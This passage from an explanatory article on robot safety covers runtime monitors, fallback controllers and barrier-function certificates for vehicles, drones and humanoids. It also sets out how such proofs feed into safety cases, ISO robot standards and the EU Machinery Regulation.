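The team tested the method on a full-size IndyNXT racing car in the rain. The car followed an aggressive racing line, and the recovery controller brought it back to a conservative one. The monitor used two numbers, the sideways distance e from the conservative line in metres and its rate of change ė in metres per second. The car was inside the tube if

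0.5e² + 1.5ė² ≤ 1.

For example, at 1 m from the line, a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s is inside the tube and 0.6 m/s is outside. About ten times per second, the planners for both lines predicted five seconds ahead. Berrueta and colleagues report that the system repeatedly recovered the car from the aggressive line at the car's handling limits.

This removes the need for an accurate model of the aggressive controller's behaviour throughout the safe set, but the recovery still needs an accurate model. When the switch happens, the car is on the same wet track and may already be close to the limit of its grip. The two-number condition also assumes that the sideways motion depends only on e and ė, although a real car's also depends on speed and friction. The proof can treat this difference as an error, but only up to the limit λρ.

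### Deadlines for controllers that adapt

A monitor can cause harm by switching to the fallback controller too soon when only the learned controller can handle the fault. If a robot loses a thruster, for example, an adaptive controller may perform badly until it has adjusted to the change. A monitor that switches during this period and never returns control would prevent the recovery.

In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) simulates a spacecraft with an adaptive neural controller that infers actuator faults during flight. Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength. Outside that range, a retrained version succeeded in only 57% to 67% of cases. A conventional controller that did not know about the faults recovered from none of them.

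Shojaei found that a shield which switches permanently to a safe-hold mode can suppress even a capable controller. He instead uses conformal prediction to set a recovery deadline, which gives the controller time to adapt, and the shield intervenes if the controller has not recovered by then. With this method the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which it failed to recover.

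A conformal deadline, calculated from past recovery times, can limit the share of successful recoveries that the shield interrupts, for example to 5% on average. But it reflects how long the controller usually needs, which may be longer than the robot has. A spacecraft far from any obstacle may be able to tumble for a minute without damage. But if the cart needs one second to adapt to weak brakes and is half a second from the wall, the deadline has to come from the distance to the wall. The monitor should therefore use the shorter of the conformal deadline and the time left in the recoverable set.

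### Failures that share a cause

A monitor and a fallback protect the robot only from faults that do not affect them too. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous error in one run out of 1,000, and the monitor misses one error in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous error goes undetected in one run out of 100,000. But if a tenth of the errors come from a sensor fault that also disables the monitor, a dangerous error goes undetected in about one run out of 9,200, about eleven times as often.

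The cart's constant distance error is such a fault. The learned controller, the monitor and the fallback all use the same reading, so the monitor calculates a safe margin until the cart hits the wall. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a review, notes that Simplex-style recovery assumes intact sensors because the simple controller needs them too. A second distance sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. For example, low sun can cause errors in two cameras facing it but would not affect an ultrasonic sensor.

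A shared model causes the same problem. If R and the certificate both assume that the brakes can decelerate the robot at 4 m/s², worn brakes invalidate both. Calculating R with 3 m/s² restores the guarantee for that amount of wear, but the monitor then switches to the fallback earlier. Reversed actuators are worse, because a fallback that relies on their normal effect pushes the robot the wrong way. In Shojaei's tests, the conventional controller failed on every fault. This shows that a simple controller is not automatically a reliable fallback, since it may be useless on a damaged spacecraft even if it is easy to verify for an undamaged one.

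*Towards Safe World Models* recommends that protective layers use partly independent evidence and that the layer deciding what the robot may do be separate from the planner, because the planner and its world model can share an error. Complete independence is hard to achieve on one robot because every layer usually depends on the same battery, actuators and floor.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

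For a wheeled robot, the fallback is usually to brake. *Planning to Stop* (2026) bases its guarantee for ground robots on a contingency brake that can safely abort each motion, though the robot then stops short of its goal. Once stopped on a level floor, the robot needs no sensors, model or further commands to stay where it is, but somebody can still walk into it, and it may block an exit.

A drone that stops its motors 10 m above the ground hits it 1.4 s later at 14 m/s, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying, either hovering or descending. That requires working motors, an estimate of the drone's tilt and a separate safety proof for the fallback. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives such a proof for a model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane with uncertain parameters. The backup controller keeps the quadrotor in a small set of safe states for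 every parameter value within known bounds, if its gains and the size of that set satisfy certain conditions. If propeller damage takes the parameters outside those bounds, neither the fallback's proof nor the original certificate holds.

Losing the position estimate makes landing harder. A drone can still hold itself level with its gyroscopes and accelerometers, but it drifts with the wind. Descending from 10 m at 1 m/s takes ten seconds, so a drone drifting at 1 m/s lands 10 m to the side of where it started. The recoverable set then has to exclude every position from which people or obstacles would be in the drone's path.

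A humanoid that locks its joints in the middle of a step falls over. In an inverted-pendulum model with the centre of mass 1 m above the ground, a centre of mass that starts at rest 1 cm in front of the point of support moves to 10 cm in front of it in just under a second. To stop from a walk, the robot has to put a foot far enough ahead for its centre of mass to come to rest above it. In the same model, that distance is the walking speed multiplied by 0.32 s, or 32 cm at 1 m/s. If the leg can reach only 50 cm ahead, the robot cannot stop in one step from more than about 1.6 m/s. The foot also has to land on firm ground, and the monitor has to raise the alarm while the leg is still swinging, because after that the robot cannot choose another foothold until its next step.

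## What a certificate contributes to a deployment decision

Before a robot starts work, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough, usually the manufacturer first and then the company that will use it. In industries such as railways and nuclear power, engineers support this kind of decision with a safety case, which makes a claim about a particular system in a particular place, presents evidence, and argues why the evidence supports the claim. A certificate contributes to the argument by proving that the claim follows from a list of assumptions. The evidence has to show that each assumption is true.

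For the braking cart, the claim might be: "On the level floor of this warehouse, with a load of at most 50 kg and a measured speed of at most 2 m/s, the cart does not hit the wall." The limits are part of the claim, so a cart that also has to drive down a ramp needs a new case.

### All the errors at once

The earlier sections treated the cart's errors separately, but a real cart can have all of them together. Suppose its brakes slow it at 3 m/s² instead of 4 and respond 50 ms late, the distance reading is 0.1 m too long, and the speed reading is 0.1 m/s too low. At a measured speed of 2 m/s, the cart is really moving at 2.1 m/s. It coasts for 50 ms and then brakes, so the measured distance at which it commands full braking has to be at least

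0.1 + 2.1 × 0.05 + 2.1²/(2 × 3) = 0.10 + 0.105 + 0.735 = 0.94 m.

The nominal proof requires the cart to start braking at least 0.5 m from the wall. If this cart waits until it is 0.5 m away, it hits the wall at 1.6 m/s. Allowing only for the worn brakes, the largest of the errors, raises the required distance to 0.67 m, and the cart still hits the wall at 1.3 m/s.

Separate allowances of 0.17 m for the brakes, 0.15 m for the sensors and 0.10 m for the delay bring the total to 0.92 m. This is 2 cm too short, and the cart touches the wall at about 0.35 m/s. The errors compound because an extra 0.1 m/s of speed adds more stopping distance when the brakes are weak and also makes the cart travel farther during the delay. At a measured 10 m/s, the total is 9 cm too short. Putting all the errors into one stopping calculation is therefore safer than adding separate allowances.

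The calculation assumes that the cart coasts during the delay. If it is still accelerating at 1 m/s², it needs 0.98 m.

By the same formula, brakes that reliably deliver 3.5 m/s² would help most, saving about 10 cm. Halving either the delay or the distance error would save 5 cm, and halving the speed error would save about 4 cm.

If the four error limits are statistical, their risks add up too. If each limit holds in 95% of runs, all four are guaranteed to hold together in only 80%, because each could fail in a different 5%. To guarantee that all four hold together in 95% of runs, the engineer needs each to hold in 98.75%, and a conformal bound at that level takes at least 79 calibration runs instead of 19.

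The errors can also have a common cause. On a wet floor, the cart brakes less well and its wheels slip as it brakes, so a speed sensor on the wheels reads too low. Testing the brakes on a wet floor and the speed sensor on a dry one would miss this combination.

### The evidence for each assumption

The table sets out the rest of the cart's safety case, with one row for each assumption.

| Assumption | Evidence before delivery | How it could become false | How anyone would notice |
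|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier condition holds throughout the safe set | A hand calculation, or a verifier's result for a learned h | An update changes the formula or the network's weights | The software version on the cart differs from the one in the proof |
| The brakes slow the cart at 3 m/s² or more | Full braking tests with a 50 kg load and worn pads | Further wear, an overload, a wet floor | A brake test at the start of each shift |
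| Braking starts within 50 ms | Measured times from command to deceleration | A new program slows the computer, or the brake sticks | Time stamps on commands and speed readings |
| The distance reading is at most 0.1 m too long | Comparison with surveyed positions along the whole approach | Dirt, a knock, or a new glass panel that the lidar cannot detect | A different type of distance sensor, or a marker at a known distance |
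| The speed reading is at most 0.1 m/s too low | Comparison with an external tracking system, including during braking | Wheel slip, or larger replacement wheels | The measured distance falls faster than the speed reading implies |
| The brakes receive the filter's command | Fault tests and failure rates of the components | A cable breaks, or a technician bypasses the filter and forgets to restore it | A watchdog circuit that brakes when commands stop arriving, and an inspection after maintenance |
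| Hitting the wall is the only harm that matters | A hazard analysis with the people who work there | Visitors enter the warehouse, or the cart starts carrying hot soup | Reports of accidents and near misses |

The proof is the evidence for the first row. For the other rows, it determines what the engineers have to measure and how accurately. Some of this evidence is easy to collect. For example, weighing the humanoid TOCABI showed that it was heavier than its model.

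The table also shows what to retest after a repair. If the operator fits different brake pads, the second row needs new tests and the third may need them, but the rest of the case still holds. A case that consists only of successful test runs does not show which results a repair affects, so the testing may have to start again.

The last row is the hardest to monitor. A sensor or an inspection can check every other assumption, but the cart has no sensor for a harm its designers did not think of. Discovering such a harm depends on people noticing a near miss and reporting it to somebody who can change the case.

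### Failure rates and theorems

Industrial safety engineers mostly work with a different kind of evidence. They divide a machine's protection into safety functions, such as stopping the machine when somebody opens a gate, and estimate how often the hardware would fail to perform each one. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. At PL d, a function fails dangerously on average between once in a million hours and once in ten million hours. SIL 2, on a second scale of safety integrity levels (SIL), covers the same range. ISO 13849-1 also defines categories of hardware structure. In category 3, a single fault does not disable the function.

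In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Matthias Umbreit, who works on the standards committees, explains the changes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The previous edition required PL d and category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. The new one largely drops this rule and gives each function its own default level. An emergency stop needs PL c. A protective stop, triggered for example by a light curtain, needs PL d, as does a function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. Designers may choose another level if they justify it with a more extensive risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are a separate class and usually need only PL b.

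*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the automation company KEBA, lists alternatives to the old minimum, including SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 260 years of continuous operation. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year, that limit still allows nearly one dangerous failure a year.

A failure rate of this kind measures how often a function fails to operate, not whether the function is sufficient when it does operate. Even if the cart's stop function never fails to start braking at 0.5 m, a cart with the errors above hits the wall every time. The theorem addresses whether the braking is sufficient, but it assumes that the brakes receive every command, so it doesn't cover how often a cable breaks.

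The theorem and the failure rate can therefore support each other. The theorem specifies what the function must do: at a measured speed of 2 m/s, it must command full braking by 0.94 m, and the robot must start to slow within 50 ms and decelerate at 3 m/s² or more. The failure rate is evidence that the hardware will do this, which is the assumption in the sixth row of the table.

Failure rates are hard to estimate for learned components. Relays wear out at unpredictable times, so engineers can estimate their failure rate by observing many of them. A neural network that is wrong about an image is wrong every time it receives that image, so its failures per hour depend on how often such images occur in a particular building.

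Suppose the cart approaches the wall ten times an hour, and a learned distance estimate exceeds its error limit in one approach out of 1,000. The assumption then fails once every 100 hours, more than 20,000 times KEBA's figure for dangerous hardware failures. Most of these errors would cause no collision, because the cart rarely needs its whole margin. But showing by testing alone that the estimate exceeds its limit as rarely as the hardware fails dangerously would require about 68 million approaches without an excessive error, which would take 770 years at ten an hour. This is a good reason to build safety functions from simple sensors and formulas where possible and to let the network control only what the filter can override.

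ISO 10218 also gives designers an agreed definition of some harms, which a certificate needs but cannot provide. The new edition includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document. One method, speed and separation monitoring, addresses the same problem as the barrier function for a person who walks towards the cart. Another, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force and pressure. The rules distinguish between clamping a person's hand and pushing their arm aside. A designer can use a force limit from the standard in a barrier function instead of choosing her own.

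### Robots that fall when they lose power

According to Umbreit, an emergency stop has to end all hazardous machine functions. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, the stop can do this by applying the brakes and cutting the power. But a humanoid that loses power while standing falls, and if it is 1.8 m tall and topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s.

No published ISO standard covers this hazard in factories. ISO members proposing a new standard wrote that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balancing robots, and that the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. They added that actively balancing robots were already in use.

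The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had started consulting its committee members on the next version, the committee draft. The draft applies to robots, whether legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home or a shop. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace.

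Until the standard is published, a manufacturer has to argue from general machinery rules that its humanoid can stop safely. A certificate could supply much of that argument if the manufacturer proved that, from every state in which somebody might press the stop button, the recovery controller can bring the robot to a stable posture before cutting the power. The proof would need the previous section's assumptions about footholds and working motors. The manufacturer would also have to show how it would protect people when those assumptions fail, for example by keeping them far enough away that the robot cannot fall on them.

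ASTM International's standard F3269, revised in 2021, describes a runtime assurance architecture for aircraft, which cannot simply stop. The architecture follows the same idea as Simplex, so the safety case concentrates on the monitor and the fallback controller. Engineers need much stronger evidence for these than for the learned controller. Designers still have to work out from which states their own aircraft can recover, and they can use a barrier function or contraction metric to do so.

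### Learned safety functions under EU law

Machinery must meet legal safety requirements before it can be sold in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the current rules, a directive from 2006, on 20 January 2027. The Regulation does not apply to aircraft that EU aviation law already covers, to most road vehicles, or to machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It therefore excludes most of the experiments described so far, but a company that sold the cart or a robot arm to a warehouse would have to comply.

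Under the Regulation, a manufacturer cannot declare that a product complies on the basis of its own assessment alone if the product's safety functions have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". MEG (2026), the EU's expert group on machinery, confirms that a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must be involved. Manufacturers may assess some other products themselves, including ordinary logic units that perform safety functions, if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are those that the EU has officially listed as a way to show compliance.

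The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure to remove or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A safety filter fits this definition. If the filter uses the handwritten formula for the cart, it contains no machine learning, and the learned controller behind it performs no safety function as long as the safety case does not rely on that controller. If a neural network represents h, or if the filter depends on a network that detects people, the learned part performs a safety function. The choice of design can therefore decide whether the manufacturer needs a notified body.

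The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights are fixed before delivery. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and the effects appear during operation. On this reading, nearly every learned certificate would need assessment by a notified body.

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) gives some support for a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, it mentions a learning phase, and its preamble describes machines that can learn to perform new actions. These passages suggest behaviour that changes after the sale. But Intertek's reading has a practical argument in its favour, since a frozen network can be just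 as wrong about an unfamiliar input as one that is still learning. The European Commission's official guide to the Regulation may help resolve the question, and IBF Solutions reports that it is due in the last quarter of 2026.

### What the law requires of the control system

Several of the Regulation's requirements resemble the conditions of a certificate. A self-evolving control system must not cause the machine to act outside its "defined task and movement space". This is close to requiring that the robot never leave a safe set, and a verified barrier function would be direct evidence that it doesn't. The Regulation does not require such a proof, and a manufacturer may show compliance in other ways. When the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the Regulation requires only that the design come as close to it as possible. If a theorem's conditions only nearly hold, however,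 its guarantee does not follow without a further argument.

The manufacturer also has to set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. This restricts robots that adjust their margins during operation. The cart could learn how well its brakes work and brake earlier as they wear, because that only makes it more cautious. If it learned to brake later, the manufacturer would have to show that the change could not create a hazard. A statistical test that supports a smaller margin with 95% confidence might not be enough, and the Regulation sets no probability below which a hazard can be ignored.

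Other requirements help to keep the safety case up to date:

- The machine must be able to report which software it needs for safe operation, and it must collect evidence of changes to that software. This is the check in the first row of the cart's table.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, as in the brake test at the start of each shift.
- Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems. The manufacturer has to ensure that these data are kept for one year.

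The Regulation does not fix how often the machine must record. If the cart stored its distance, speed, proposed command, actual command and barrier value 1,000 times per second, at eight bytes per number, a year of continuous operation would take up about 1.3 terabytes. This record would show every moment at which h was negative or the filter used slack. But the recording's only legal purpose is to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. The rule does not require anyone to search the data for near misses, so the company that operates the robot has to arrange that itself.

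### Rules that are still changing

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Before it, a manufacturer might have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation for the same learned safety function. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements for AI will now move into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write them in additional legal acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so learned safety functions could be on sale for about 18 months before the detailed AI requirements take effect.

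The harmonised standards are also changing. On 7 September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 to the list of harmonised standards for the old directive. A manufacturer who follows the standard can now presume that a robot meets the requirements the standard covers. But the same decision repeals the list on 20 January 2027, when the new Regulation replaces the directive. In April 2026, the Commission told the expert group that publishing a first list for the Regulation was a priority. EUROGIP noted in August that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act where these cover the requirements.

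The Regulation puts a category of machinery on the stricter list, which requires a notified body, if the category presents a serious potential risk and, for example, lacks suitable standards or involves technology for which risk assessment methods are still uncertain. The Commission can later move a category to the less strict list. If engineers agreed on how to verify a learned barrier function and measure the errors it has to tolerate, those methods could become part of a standard and eventually support such a move.

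### Changes after the sale

A change to a robot can invalidate a proof without invalidating the legal approval. The proof of a learned certificate applies to one set of weights, so any retraining requires a new verification, however small the change. The Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a much narrower category. It covers changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that call for certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system.

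Suppose the cart's manufacturer announces from the start that it will retrain the network every month and covers these updates in its risk assessment. An update is then not a substantial modification, even though it invalidates the previous proof. A responsible manufacturer would still verify each new version and include the verification in the safety case. If a customer regularly loads 80 kg onto a cart whose safety case is based on 50 kg, the assumption about the brakes may no longer hold, even though nobody has modified the machine. The manufacturer has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse in advance, and this surely includes overloading a cart.

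The Regulation also requires member states to send the Commission data on accidents and serious close calls every five years, with the first deadline in July 2025. The Commission uses the data to decide which machines need stricter assessment, but five years is a long time for robots whose software changes every month. National authorities can act sooner in individual cases. If they find that a machine meets every legal requirement but still endangers people, they must make the manufacturer remove the risk, withdraw the machine from sale or recall it.
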